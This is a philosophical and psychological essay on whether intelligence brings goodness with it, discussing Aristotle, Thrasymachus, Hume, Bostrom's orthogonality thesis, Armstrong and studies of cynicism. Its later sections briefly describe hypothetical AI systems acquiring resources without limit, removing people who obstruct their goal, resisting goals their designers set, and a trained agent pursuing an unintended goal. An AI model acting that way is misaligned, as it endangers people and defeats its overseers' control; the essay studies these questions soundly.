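# Whether intelligence and moral wisdom rise together

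## What would it mean for intelligence and moral wisdom to rise together?

Philosophers, psychologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether a mind that becomes better at thinking also becomes better at treating others well. Some people hold that a mind clever enough would also be good. Others think that the cleverest people are the ruthless ones. A third group holds that we can't infer what a person or machine wants from how clever it is. Aristotle discussed an early form of the problem in *Nicomachean Ethics* around 350 BCE. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, framed the modern argument about machines that might one day think far better than people do. People in this debate often use the same words for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

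### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end, whatever the end is. A burglar can have it as well as a detective. Bostrom illustrates how little this includes with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is completely indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, and says only that the man could still reason very well about means. He might, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays.

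Psychologists usually use "intelligence" to mean general intelligence, which is what different mental tests measure in common. Charles Spearman discovered in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in every one, with a general component (written *g*) that accounted for around 40% of the differences in people's performance (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*). The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skills specific to particular tests, and error. Scores are also stable, with those at age 11 and at about 80 correlating at 0.6 to 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But nobody knows what causes *g*. Because *g* summarises how people differ, measuring it in crows or computers would require other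 tests and a population of crows or computers to compare.

Researchers disagree about how far the two meanings overlap. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, intelligence correlates at only about 0.20 to 0.35 with performance on tasks that require sound reasoning about probability and evidence. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, even a correlation of 0.35 would put about 39 of every 100 people in the upper half on intelligence in the lower half on reasoning. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the writer who coined the word "dysrationalia" defines it as an inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence. But *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) describes research that found rational decision-making very closely tied to general intelligence.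 The dispute matters here because much of the evidence about people comes from test scores, whereas Bostrom's argument about machines concerns instrumental rationality. On either meaning, high intelligence does not determine what goals a person or machine has.

### The parts of moral wisdom

Moral wisdom means seeing what matters morally in a situation, caring about it, and acting on it well. Seeing it depends on moral knowledge, which means knowing what is right, or at least what others believe is right. Caring about it is moral motivation, the desire to do what is right or to spare others harm, and acting on it is conduct.

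A con man may have excellent moral knowledge. He knows what his victims regard as loyalty and fair dealing, and he uses that knowledge to take their savings. A clerk who knows the accounts are false, and hates it, may still lose his nerve and sign them. A man may also behave impeccably for years because he is afraid of the police.

Aristotle noticed several of these gaps. He writes that practical wisdom issues commands while "understanding" only judges, so a person can judge another man's duties soundly without being wise. He also observes that people who do what the law requires unwillingly, or out of ignorance, are not necessarily just, even though they do everything a good man ought to do. This second point makes morality hard to measure, because an experimenter who counts donations observes conduct and has to infer the motive. A questionnaire about moral dilemmas tests moral knowledge,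 which people can show without caring about morality.

### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

Book VI of the *Ethics* contains the classic account of how cleverness and wisdom are related. Aristotle defines cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever aim we have set ourselves, which is very close to instrumental rationality. Cleverness deserves praise if the aim is noble, and is "mere smartness" if the aim is bad. A clever bad man will get what he set out to get by calculation, but Aristotle adds that he will have got himself a great evil. Aristotle is criticizing the man's aim without denying his skill.

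Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) requires both cleverness and a good aim. Aristotle argues that a clever bad person cannot discover the good aim as he would any other fact. In his account, reasoning about action begins from a premise of the form "since the best end is such and such", and only a good person sees this premise correctly, because wickedness deceives us about it. Pleasure and pain distort judgements about what to do, but not the judgement that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, so a corrupt person can still be an excellent geometer.

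This psychological claim is open to doubt. The confidence trickster seems to see quite well what is good without being moved by it. A defender of Aristotle can reply that the trickster knows only what other people call good and has never seen it as a goal for himself. It is hard to say what observation would settle the matter, which is one reason to treat knowledge and motivation separately from the start.

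Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from skill by comparing deliberate and accidental mistakes. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, since he still has the skill. But doing wrong on purpose is worse than doing it by accident, because a person who does so lacks practical wisdom.

For Aristotle, moral wisdom requires cleverness, but a person can be clever without being morally wise. He thinks Socrates was right that the virtues involve practical wisdom but wrong that they are only forms of it. Good impulses are not enough either. Aristotle compares someone who is naturally brave or just, but has no reason to guide that disposition, to a strong body that moves without sight and so falls heavily.

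If wisdom requires both cleverness and good aims, as it does on Aristotle's account, cleverness and wisdom will be correlated even when clever people have no better aims than anyone else. Suppose fifty of a hundred people are clever. Twenty have good aims, ten among the clever and ten among the rest, so good aims and cleverness are unrelated. Only the ten clever people with good aims are wise, which gives a correlation of about 0.33 between cleverness and wisdom. Any measure of "wisdom" that counts good reasoning toward the score will produce something similar, so a link between test scores and measured wisdom is weak evidence about whether clever people care more.

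The cleverness that wisdom needs may not be the kind that tests measure. Aristotle says that young men become good mathematicians but aren't expected to have practical wisdom, because wisdom deals with particular cases, which take years to learn. He describes Thales and Anaxagoras as men who knew remarkable and difficult things but were ignorant of their own advantage. Deary and colleagues report that performance on tests of active mental work falls from young or middle adulthood onwards, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady. If Aristotle is right about experience, a person could grow wiser while some of their test scores fall. Whether intelligence and wisdom rise together within one life is a separate question from whether they do so across a population.

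### Cruelty, greed and what resembles them

Cruelty is causing suffering because one wants the suffering or enjoys it. Statman (2022) gives a similar account in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*. He treats cruelty as a disposition to delight in inflicting suffering, and identifies it with what psychologists study as "everyday sadism". He sees it as primarily a property of people, and their actions are not always a reliable guide to it. In *Cruelty's rewards*, Nell (2006) defines cruelty more widely, as the deliberate infliction of pain, "sometimes indifferently, but often with delight". That definition is too wide here. A dentist who drills a tooth while thinking about something else inflicts pain deliberately and with some indifference, but few people would call him cruel. In *Explaining human cruelty*, a reply to Nell, Zangwill (2006) asked which definitions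 of cruelty Nell was proposing to use.

Cruelty most resembles harm done as a side effect, but the two differ in motive. The owners of a mine that poisons a river want the copper, and they would lose nothing they cared about if they could get it at the same price with a clean river. A sadist, by contrast, would be disappointed to learn that his victim had felt nothing. Motive doesn't determine the size of the harm, and the mine may well hurt more people than the sadist ever could.

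Greed is wanting ever more for oneself, for its own sake, with little regard to what others lose. Researchers agree that greed is insatiable but disagree about the rest of this definition. Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2022), in *Dispositional greed scales*, compared five questionnaires built on rival definitions. Two use definitions that mention only the desire for more. A third uses a definition that includes a willingness to let others lose out for one's own gain, and its items cover cheating and accepting that other people may suffer damage. A fourth is based on a definition of greed as a tendency to manipulate and betray others for personal gain. In a sample of 1,000 Americans, all five correlated at 0.72 or higher, so in practice they identify much the same people as greedy. That does not settle which definition is right, partly because the fourth questionnaire has no items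 that seem to cover betrayal.

Greed also differs from ordinary self-interest, since a person can look after his own interests and still know when he has enough. People don't make this distinction in everyday speech, though. *Defining greed* found that Dutch and American participants saw both "self-interested" and "never satisfied" as central features of greed. Yet *Disentangling greed and self-interest* (Zeelenberg, Evans and colleagues, 2024) found in three surveys that greed was distinct from both self-interest and concern for others.

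Gathering resources as a means to another goal can look like greed. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only ultimate goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. It would have reason to acquire computers and energy without limit, and possibly to remove people who threatened the project. But it would have no use for a computer that didn't help with pi, whereas a greedy person would keep one anyway. People also have mixed motives for gathering resources. Bostrom mentions comfort, status, mates, friends, influence and, less commonly, altruistic aims.

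Ruthlessness is a readiness to harm others whenever doing so serves one's purpose, and it differs from both vices. Greedy people are often ruthless, but people with admirable purposes sometimes are too.

### Separable does not mean uncorrelated

Two traits are separable if either can exist without the other. They are uncorrelated in a population if higher levels of one do not tend to go with higher or lower levels of the other. People arguing about intelligence and goodness often confuse separability with lack of correlation.

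Childhood intelligence and long life are a good example of traits that are separable but still correlated. Thinking quickly doesn't entail living long, and some slow children live to ninety. Yet Deary and colleagues report that an advantage of 15 IQ points in youth typically goes with a 20–25% lower risk of death and of several major illnesses over the following decades. Expressed as a correlation, the link between childhood scores and mortality is about 0.15 to 0.2, which means the two share at most about 4% of their variation (0.2 squared). An insurer with a million customers could make money from a link that weak, but it would be nearly useless for predicting how long one particular child will live.

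Goodness might be related to intelligence in the same loose way. The orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that a mind at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, is about which combinations are possible. A survey finding that more intelligent people give more to charity would not refute it, and the thesis gives no reason to expect a survey to find no such link. As Bostrom puts it, humans form a small and fairly tight cluster among all possible minds, so a correlation found among them could depend on human brains or upbringing and not appear in other species or in machines.

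### Four claims

These distinctions separate the vague idea that intelligence and goodness are connected (or aren't) into four claims, and different evidence counts against each.

1. Intelligence guarantees goodness. One highly intelligent and reliably cruel agent would refute this, provided that its defenders say in advance how much intelligence they mean. Otherwise they can answer every clever villain by saying that he was not quite clever enough.

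2. Intelligence makes goodness more likely. Clever villains are no objection here, since the claim allows for exceptions. What would count against it is a large and representative sample in which more intelligent people behave no better than others. A difference that vanished when researchers compared people of similar income and schooling would weaken it too.

3. Intelligence is independent of goodness. A reliable correlation in either direction counts against this as a statement about a population. Taken as a statement about what is possible, it would fall only to a proof that some combination of mind and motive cannot exist.

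4. Intelligence favours ruthlessness. On this view more intelligent agents tend to be crueller, greedier or readier to dominate, that is, to control others or take from them by force or threat. Samples in which they are no more exploitative than anyone else would count against it. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, call one version the "evil genius" hypothesis, and found no consistent support for it across 48 samples.

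These claims may be true of some parts of moral wisdom and false of others. Intelligence could make moral knowledge more likely, since knowledge depends partly on learning and inference, and still be unrelated to moral motivation. Greater intelligence might then lead to better or worse conduct, depending on what the person wanted and could get away with.

Someone who says that cruelty and greed are not markers of intelligence denies only that intelligence favours ruthlessness, and only for those two vices. A trait is a marker of intelligence if people who have it are more likely to be intelligent. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 100 are highly intelligent and 50 are cruel. If 10 of the cruel people are highly intelligent, the rate among them is 20%, double the rate in the whole group, so cruelty is a marker of intelligence. If 2 are, the rate is 4%, and cruel people are less likely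 than others to be highly intelligent. If 5 are, the rate is 10%, the same as in the whole group, so cruelty doesn't change the odds. But those five people are still both highly intelligent and cruel, which is enough to refute the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness.

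## Why do people take ruthlessness for a sign of intelligence?

In Book I of Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BCE, the rhetoric teacher Thrasymachus argues that injustice benefits a person more than justice does. When Socrates asks whether justice is then a vice, Thrasymachus says no, but he calls it "noble simplicity" and calls injustice good judgement. He thinks unjust people are clever and good if they can carry their injustice through on a large scale and bring whole cities under their control. He accepts that pickpockets also profit if they aren't caught, but doesn't consider them worth discussing.

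Socrates remarks that Thrasymachus's view is harder to answer than the usual one. Most people who envy successful wrongdoers still admit that the wrongdoing is shameful, and an opponent can use that admission to argue against them. Thrasymachus does not admit it, so Socrates has to attack his claim that the unjust man is clever.

### Socrates on experts and greed

His argument turns on *pleonexia*, the urge to have more than one's share, or more than everybody else. It runs roughly as follows.

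1. A just man does not try to outdo other just men, only unjust ones.
2. An unjust man tries to outdo everyone, because he wants the most for himself.
3. A musician tuning a lyre does not try to outdo another musician in tightening the strings, though he does expect to outdo someone who knows no music. A doctor prescribing a diet behaves in the same way towards other doctors and towards laymen.
4. People who are ignorant of a craft try to outdo experts and non-experts alike.
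5. The just man therefore resembles the expert, and the unjust man resembles the ignoramus.
6. People have the qualities of those they resemble, as Thrasymachus has already agreed.
7. Experts are wise and good at what they do. So the just man is wise and good, and the unjust man is ignorant and bad.

Thrasymachus gives in, sweating and blushing, but he had better answers available. One is that "outdo" changes meaning during the argument. The Greek phrase is *pleon echein*, literally "to have more". The unjust man wants more money and power than other people have. A bad tuner who tightens a string past the right pitch has made a mistake, but he hasn't tried to take anything from the musician. Step 6 is also doubtful. A man with no ambition doesn't try to outdo experts in tuning lyres, but that doesn't make him a musician.

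The weakest point is the analogy between living and practising a craft. A string has a correct pitch, and two good musicians will both stop when they reach it. The analogy holds only if there is also a correct amount of wealth and power, which a wise man would recognise and stop at. Thrasymachus has no reason to grant this. He could point to generals and wrestlers, who spend their careers trying to beat other experts without showing any ignorance of their craft.

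A defender of Socrates can reply that experts share a standard even when they compete. Two chess masters would often agree on the best move in a position, and neither would look for a better one. But two competent tyrants could likewise agree on the best way to seize a city, and each would still want the city for himself. So the argument gives no reason to think that unjust people are bad at choosing means. They may be wrong about what to want if there is such a thing as having enough, but Socrates assumes that there is without showing it.

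Socrates's argument fails, but that doesn't prove Thrasymachus right. Thrasymachus offers no evidence that unjust people in general are clever, and he praises only those who succeed. Psychologists have since tested whether ordinary people share his impression, starting with behavior much milder than tyranny.

### Harsh critics

In *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983), Teresa Amabile tested whether readers think negative reviewers are more intelligent than positive ones. She used excerpts from real book reviews, along with versions edited to change the balance of praise and criticism but not the content. One group of 55 students read excerpts from two *New York Times* reviews by the same reviewer.

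Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert than the positive ones, but less likeable. They did so even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful, so the readers were not simply responding to better arguments.

Amabile connected her result with the tendency of intellectually insecure people to be critical of others. If harshness makes people look clever, insecure people have a reason to be harsh. Harshness would then be a poor guide to ability, since a dull student can call a novel derivative as easily as a bright one can.

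Harsh judgement isn't the same as ruthlessness, though. A critic may attack a bad book because he cares about the people who might waste their time on it. Negativity also doesn't impress people in every setting. Kim and Goodman, in *Are Critics More Credible?*, found that people who leave negative reviews seem less credible and are less persuasive than those who leave positive ones. They attribute this to a norm of positivity. Their result is compatible with Amabile's, because harshness may make a critic seem clever and also make readers less likely to believe him.

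### Cynics

In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) studied cynicism, which they define as the belief that self-interest is the ultimate motive behind all human actions, including those that look generous. A person can hold this belief about others without being ruthless. For example, an honest bookkeeper may be convinced that everybody else in the firm is stealing.

Their first four studies measured what people expect of cynics. In one of them, 195 participants read about a cynic and an idealist and decided which would do better at various tasks. For tasks and abilities that call for thinking, such as solving a maths problem, they chose the cynic 70% of the time on average. The effect size *d* was 0.76, where *d* is the distance of the average answer from indifference, divided by the spread of the answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.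 Cynical and non-cynical participants gave much the same answers.

The effect shrank when Stavrova and Ehlebracht replaced "idealistic" with "positive" in the description, since an idealist may sound naive, and dropped a set of social tasks that might have sharpened the contrast. Participants chose the cynic only 56% of the time, and *d* fell to 0.20. Because both changes came at once, it is unclear which mattered more. A group of 137 German students, who saw only how the two people had filled in a questionnaire, picked the cynic 62% of the time (*d* = 0.48). When 152 British adults could choose any mixture of the two characters, their ideal candidate for intellectual work was 56% cynic and 44% non-cynic (*d* = 0.46), which is a preference for slight suspicion rather than ruthlessness.

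People thought much less of the cynic's social skills. For tasks such as cheering up a lovesick teenager, participants in the original study chose him only 6% of the time. They seem to have imagined someone like Amabile's harsh reviewer, sharp but not much fun to be with.

### Whether cynics are in fact cleverer

Stavrova and Ehlebracht compared these expectations with test results in three further studies and found that cynics generally did worse. Among 9,197 German adults, cynicism correlated at −0.25 with an index of reasoning, processing speed, reading, mathematics, science and computer skills. The link was strongest for reading (−0.26) and very weak for processing speed (−0.07). It remained after they allowed for education, income, age, native language and personality. In another German sample, 879 people took an ability test at 16 to 18, and those with higher scores were less cynical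 one to seven years later (−0.17).

The largest study used data from 192,115 people in 30 countries. On average, cynicism correlated at −0.16 with both literacy and numeracy, at −0.14 with computer skills and at −0.19 with education. These correlations are weak, and many cynics are clever, but contrary to popular belief, more cynical people tended to have slightly lower skills and less education.

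The strength of the link also depended on the country. Stavrova and Ehlebracht combined measures of corruption and the rule of law into an index of how far a society justifies cynicism. For each one-point worsening of the index, cynicism rose by 0.32 points on a five-point scale among people whose literacy was one standard deviation above average, and by 0.19 points among those one standard deviation below. Among people with the lowest literacy scores, who were cynical everywhere, it did not reliably change.

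In corrupt countries, the gap in literacy between cynics and other people nearly closed, but it didn't reverse. In Russia, which had the worst score on the index, the correlation between cynicism and literacy was still slightly negative (−0.07), compared with −0.29 in Denmark, which had the best. Singapore was one exception. It scores almost as well as Denmark on the index, yet cynicism there had no reliable link with literacy.

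The international survey's results call for caution because it measured cynicism with only two statements, and agreeing with either one counted as cynical. If less educated people agree more readily with any statement in a questionnaire, they will look more cynical than they are. That can't explain everything, because people in the survey of German adults placed themselves between two opposing statements, and the link was stronger. The cause of the link is also uncertain. Able people may be less cynical because they avoid being cheated, or because they live in safer places among people who treat them well. Cynics may also learn less because they distrust what others tell them.

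Stavrova and Ehlebracht suggest several reasons why the mistaken belief survives. People who trust a swindler find out that they were wrong, often in front of their friends, but people who refuse to deal with an honest stranger usually never learn what they missed, so their caution continues to look shrewd. In trust games, a player decides whether to give money to a stranger, who may return a share of the profit or keep it all. Experiments with these games suggest that such caution costs money, because people who are willing to trust typically earn more. Fiction may also reinforce the belief. Sherlock Holmes and Dr House live in worlds where somebody is usually lying, so their suspicions keep being proved right.

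### The opposite belief

If people simply thought that clever minds were ruthless, they should expect a more intelligent person to be less moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, found the reverse in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards to suit the results.)

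In a typical study, participants read about a man called Tom or an artificial intelligence called OmegaAI, whose intelligence experts had rated as extremely high or very low. Those who read about high intelligence expected the character to be more moral. In another version, participants rated the same character's morality before and after a breakthrough, in medicine for Tom or in machine learning for OmegaAI, made him or it superhumanly intelligent. The ratings rose for both, and the AI's rose by about 0.9 points more on a seven-point scale.

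Because "intelligent" is a compliment, people who hear someone called intelligent may readily believe other compliments about them. Myers and Everett therefore ran three studies in which they told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to instrumental rationality. They also split morality into two parts. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered concern about avoiding harm, desire to help, and fairness.

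Ratings of moral competence and moral motivation both rose with intelligence, and competence rose more. When Tom or OmegaAI became more intelligent, ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points out of seven, with no reliable difference between the two. Ratings of moral motivation also rose for both, but the effect was larger for the AI (*d* = 1.07) than for Tom (*d* = 0.56). That difference disappeared when Myers and Everett asked participants directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait. The effect for moral competence was 1.25 for both, and the effect for moral motivation was 0.92 for the AI and 0.89 for Tom. There is therefore good evidence that people in these samples believe greater intelligence brings better motives, but the evidence that they believe it more strongly about machines is mixed.

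The rise in moral competence is reasonable enough, since someone who becomes better at predicting things in general will probably become better at predicting who gets hurt. The rise in moral motivation is harder to justify, because participants knew only that Tom had become better at getting what he wanted, not what that was.

Myers and Everett argue that a simple halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person seem good in every way, cannot fully explain their findings, because it should raise all ratings equally and intelligence raised ratings of competence more than ratings of motivation. But a halo effect could still explain part of the result, since it need not raise every rating by the same amount. The comparisons were also extreme. Someone who expects more concern for others from a genius than from a person of very low intelligence may see no moral difference between a bright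 accountant and an average one.

In one of the studies that defined intelligence as achieving goals, participants thought a more intelligent Tom would care more about others, but they trusted him no more than before and considered him somewhat more dangerous (*d* = 0.29). They may have reasoned that greater intelligence would make him less likely to want to hurt anyone, but more capable of it if he wanted to.

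Koverola and colleagues, whom Myers and Everett cite, found that participants associated immorality with superhuman ability gained through brain technology. Myers and Everett suggest that enhancing a human being offends people's sense of what is natural. That explanation doesn't fit easily with their own study, in which Tom became superhumanly intelligent by taking a pill and participants still rated him as slightly more moral.

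### How people can hold both beliefs

Amabile's readers and Myers and Everett's participants drew conclusions from different cues. A harsh review and a low opinion of people are both judgements, and people may take them as signs that someone has looked closely and hasn't been fooled. Neither is evidence that the person lies or steals. Stavrova and Ehlebracht mention research by Evans and van de Calseyde in which distrust could look like competence once perceived moral character was held constant. So people may admire suspicion as long as they have no reason to think the suspicious person is dishonest.

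People seem to judge immoral people as less intelligent. When Myers and Everett described a human (Tom) or an AI (OmegaAI) as very low in morality, participants rated them as less intelligent, and rated the immoral Tom even lower than an equally immoral AI (*d* = 0.71). Myers and Everett also describe earlier experiments by Stellar and Willer, in which participants judged people who had committed immoral acts to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to how well someone does a job.

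Part of the result about Tom may come from the wording. Myers and Everett told participants that morality includes the ability to make morally good decisions and knowing to do the right thing. By that definition, a man who is very low in morality is bad at one kind of thinking. A con man who understands what he is doing to his victims would not fit that description, and participants might have thought him cleverer.

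People can expect the clever to be both more suspicious and more decent without contradicting themselves. Sherlock Holmes, for example, trusts almost nobody and spends his time protecting the innocent. Someone with him in mind could assign the maths problem to the cynic, expect a genius to behave well, and think that most burglars are stupid. These beliefs may still be false, as the one about cynics appears to be.

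None of these researchers asked participants about the sort of man Thrasymachus admired, who succeeds through force and fraud on a large scale. Such a man probably does look clever, and he might be clever even if ruthless people in general are not. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ruthless people are highly intelligent, the same rate as among everyone else, and that 50 of those 100 rise to power, but only 50 of the other 900 do. Half of the ruthless people in power will then be highly intelligent, even though ruthlessness and intelligence are unrelated. If success depends on intelligence to the same extent for honest people, half of the honest people in power will be highly intelligent too. But somebody who compares a famous tyrant with his kind neighbour, rather than with an equally successful honest man, will conclude that the tyrant is intelligent because he is ruthless.

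## Does intelligence by itself bring any values with it?

*A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), by the philosopher David Hume, contains the classic argument that intelligence by itself brings no values with it. In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", Hume argued that reason can't start an action on its own, and therefore can't oppose a passion either. By "passions" he meant desires and emotions of every kind, including mild ones. He disagreed with most earlier moral philosophers, who had described reason and passion as competing for control of a person and had said that virtuous people let reason win.

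Hume says we use reason either to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or to learn what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what will pay his debts, and if he cared nothing about debts or money, the total wouldn't move him to do anything. Likewise, it makes no difference to us that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both. Reason can therefore direct an impulse but not produce one, and since only an impulse can hold back another impulse, reason cannot oppose desire. Hume concludes that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

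Hume adds a second argument, about truth. A belief represents the world and can get it wrong, but he thinks a passion represents nothing. He says his anger no more refers to anything else than his thirst or his height does. A desire can't be false, so it can't contradict reason. We may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it depends on believing in something that doesn't exist, or if the person chooses means that won't work, but in both cases the mistake is in the judgement. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

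This second argument is less convincing than the first. A man who is angry with his brother for selling the family house seems to represent the sale as an injury, and he could be wrong about that. Hume would have to say that only a judgement accompanying the anger represents the sale this way. His first argument doesn't depend on this point. To answer that argument, an opponent would need to produce reasoning that gives a new final goal to someone who started out caring about nothing connected with that goal.

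Hume thinks that neither extreme selfishness nor extreme self-sacrifice is contrary to reason. His examples are preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, and choosing one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest discomfort.

He also explains why people believe otherwise. Some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake them for reason. His examples include benevolence, resentment, love of life and kindness to children. A father who quietly saves for his daughter's schooling may think he does it from reason alone. Similarly, we might mistake a cold-blooded murderer's calm for unusual intelligence.

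In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argues that morality moves people to act, that reason alone can't, and that the rules of morality are therefore not conclusions of reason. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," he writes. He argues that anyone who says moral laws bind every rational mind must show that perceiving those laws would move every such mind, and that we can learn about this causal connection only from experience. Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone wants, may reject parts of this argument.

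### Bostrom's thesis and its caveats

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is narrower than Hume's claim because it leaves open whether some goals are irrational. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. More or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent, such as a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

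Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. An agent also doesn't really have a goal unless the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long.

In 2012 he called these constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that he dropped the word from his later book *Superintelligence*, and objects that the exceptions defeat the thesis as strictly stated, since they rule out indefinitely many combinations of goal and intelligence. This is a fair criticism of the wording, although "more or less" leaves some room for exceptions. But the exceptions don't favour kindness over cruelty. Both require an agent to understand that another creature can suffer and to work out what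 would make it suffer, which an earthworm presumably can't do.

The thesis also doesn't require Hume to be right. Bostrom gives three ways it could be true even if some beliefs, such as the belief that torture is wrong, motivate whoever holds them.

- The agent might have other desires strong enough to override anything the belief made it want.
- It might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring a belief of that kind.
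- It might be so unlike a human being that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires, and still steer effectively towards a goal.

Anyone who has gone on gambling while believing it was wrong has experienced something like overriding desire. But Bostrom doesn't show that such a desire would remain strong in a more intelligent agent. We don't know whether a gambler who became ten times cleverer would still want to gamble. Bostrom's suggestion about missing beliefs works only if an extremely intelligent mind can fail to grasp something important about morality. The alien design is the hardest to judge because he doesn't describe how it would work.

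### Armstrong on what people could build

Armstrong (2013) defends a restricted version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He admits that Bostrom's version is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted to be much less efficient could hardly have become intelligent, and an agent that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use. He claims that, with those exceptions, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

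Armstrong argues for this by listing what a critic would have to believe. If no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of making paperclips, then a rich society that badly wanted to build such an agent, and had a million years to do it, would have to fail. No system of rewards could train one, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one. The society couldn't even organise itself to make paperclips efficiently, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

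People use their full intelligence for ends they don't share. Armstrong mentions employees who organise the logistics of genocide for a salary, and notes that threatening someone with a gun changes what they work for but not how clever they are. These cases show that planning skill can serve almost any purpose. They show less clearly that the purpose could be the planner's own final goal, since the employee still wants the money. Armstrong replies that a designer could build the employee and the employer into one machine, and the machine as a whole would pursue the employer's goal.

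He also lists scientists of very different moral character, from Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who directed Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. These examples refute the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, but they can't show whether scientists are better or worse than other people on average.

Armstrong's fallback position is that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals extremely little. He doesn't claim to have proved the stronger view, that people could build a superintelligent machine with any goal they liked.

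### An example with numbers

In one standard model of a rational agent, predictions and goals are separate parts of a calculation. For each action, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by the value it places on that outcome, and adds up the results:

Expected value of an action = Σ P(outcome given action) × U(outcome)

Here P is probability and U is utility, which measures how much the agent wants the outcome. U is negative if the agent wants to avoid the outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

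Suppose a man is drowning, and an agent on the bank can either throw him a rope (action A), which will save him with probability 0.9, or run for help (action B), which will save him with probability 0.2. A kind agent assigns utility U = 1 to his rescue, a hostile agent assigns U = −1, and both assign U = 0 to no rescue.

| Agent | Expected value of A (rope) | Expected value of B (running for help) | Choice |
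|---|---|---|---|
| Kind (U = 1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Hostile (U = −1) | −0.9 | −0.2 | B |

The two agents make identical predictions and search the same options in the same way, and differ only by a minus sign.

Greater intelligence would make each agent better at getting what it wants. If both begin with the probabilities the wrong way round, the kind agent runs for help, which leaves the man with a 0.2 chance of survival, and the hostile agent throws the rope, which mistakenly gives him a 0.9 chance. If both then learn the true probabilities, his chance rises by 0.7 with the kind agent and falls by 0.7 with the hostile one.

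A third agent might set U = 0 for the rescue. If it cares about nothing else, the calculation gives it no reason to act, just as it gives none to Hume's merchant if he has no interest in money. If it cares slightly about keeping its rope dry, it will run for help, as the hostile agent does. An onlooker who saw only this choice couldn't tell the two agents apart, although only the hostile one wants the man to drown. An agent would be cruel in the strict sense only if it valued his suffering itself.

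Armstrong describes a way of dividing this calculation between two machines. One is an "oracle", a hypothetical superintelligence that only answers questions about what would happen. The other is a less intelligent machine, which could have any goal. It would query the oracle about each possible action and choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent agent with that goal. So if only agents with certain goals could be superintelligent, nobody could build an oracle.

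If intelligence means skill at predicting and planning, an intelligent agent can therefore be either cruel or kind. The two may not be equally likely, because intelligence can be correlated with a trait without requiring it.

It also doesn't follow that we can easily give a machine the goals we choose, as Bostrom points out in a footnote. Armstrong adds that programmers may install exactly the goal they specified and only later realise that they wanted something else. Training can also produce a goal other than the one specified. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a simple agent that Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained to play a game with keys and chests. The agent came to value the keys for their own sake and collected them even when that meant opening fewer chests.

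The same paper warns against assuming that such errors will grow into catastrophes, partly because current language models can easily explain why ignoring the chests would be a mistake. This is some evidence that the models understand what their designers want, but weaker evidence about what they will pursue, because an agent can understand someone's aim without sharing it.

### Is the thesis true only by definition?

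If intelligence is skill at choosing the means to a goal, it may seem trivial that intelligence doesn't determine the goal itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could also count as a form of intelligence. An agent with that ability might resist a goal its designers gave it.

But even with a narrow definition of intelligence, the thesis makes a claim that could be false. In the same way, defining wealth without mentioning happiness doesn't tell us whether rich people can be miserable. Skill at choosing means could have turned out to require particular goals, and it does rule out a few, such as wanting to be inefficient. If we instead define intelligence to include good judgement about goals, we will still want to know whether a machine could plan brilliantly without that judgement. Bostrom focuses on planning because he wants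 to predict what powerful systems would do.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more specific objection, which Häggström (2021) sets out and tries to answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. They argue that a superintelligent machine is by definition far better than people in virtually every field of thought, including ethics, so it would surely work out that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and change its goal.

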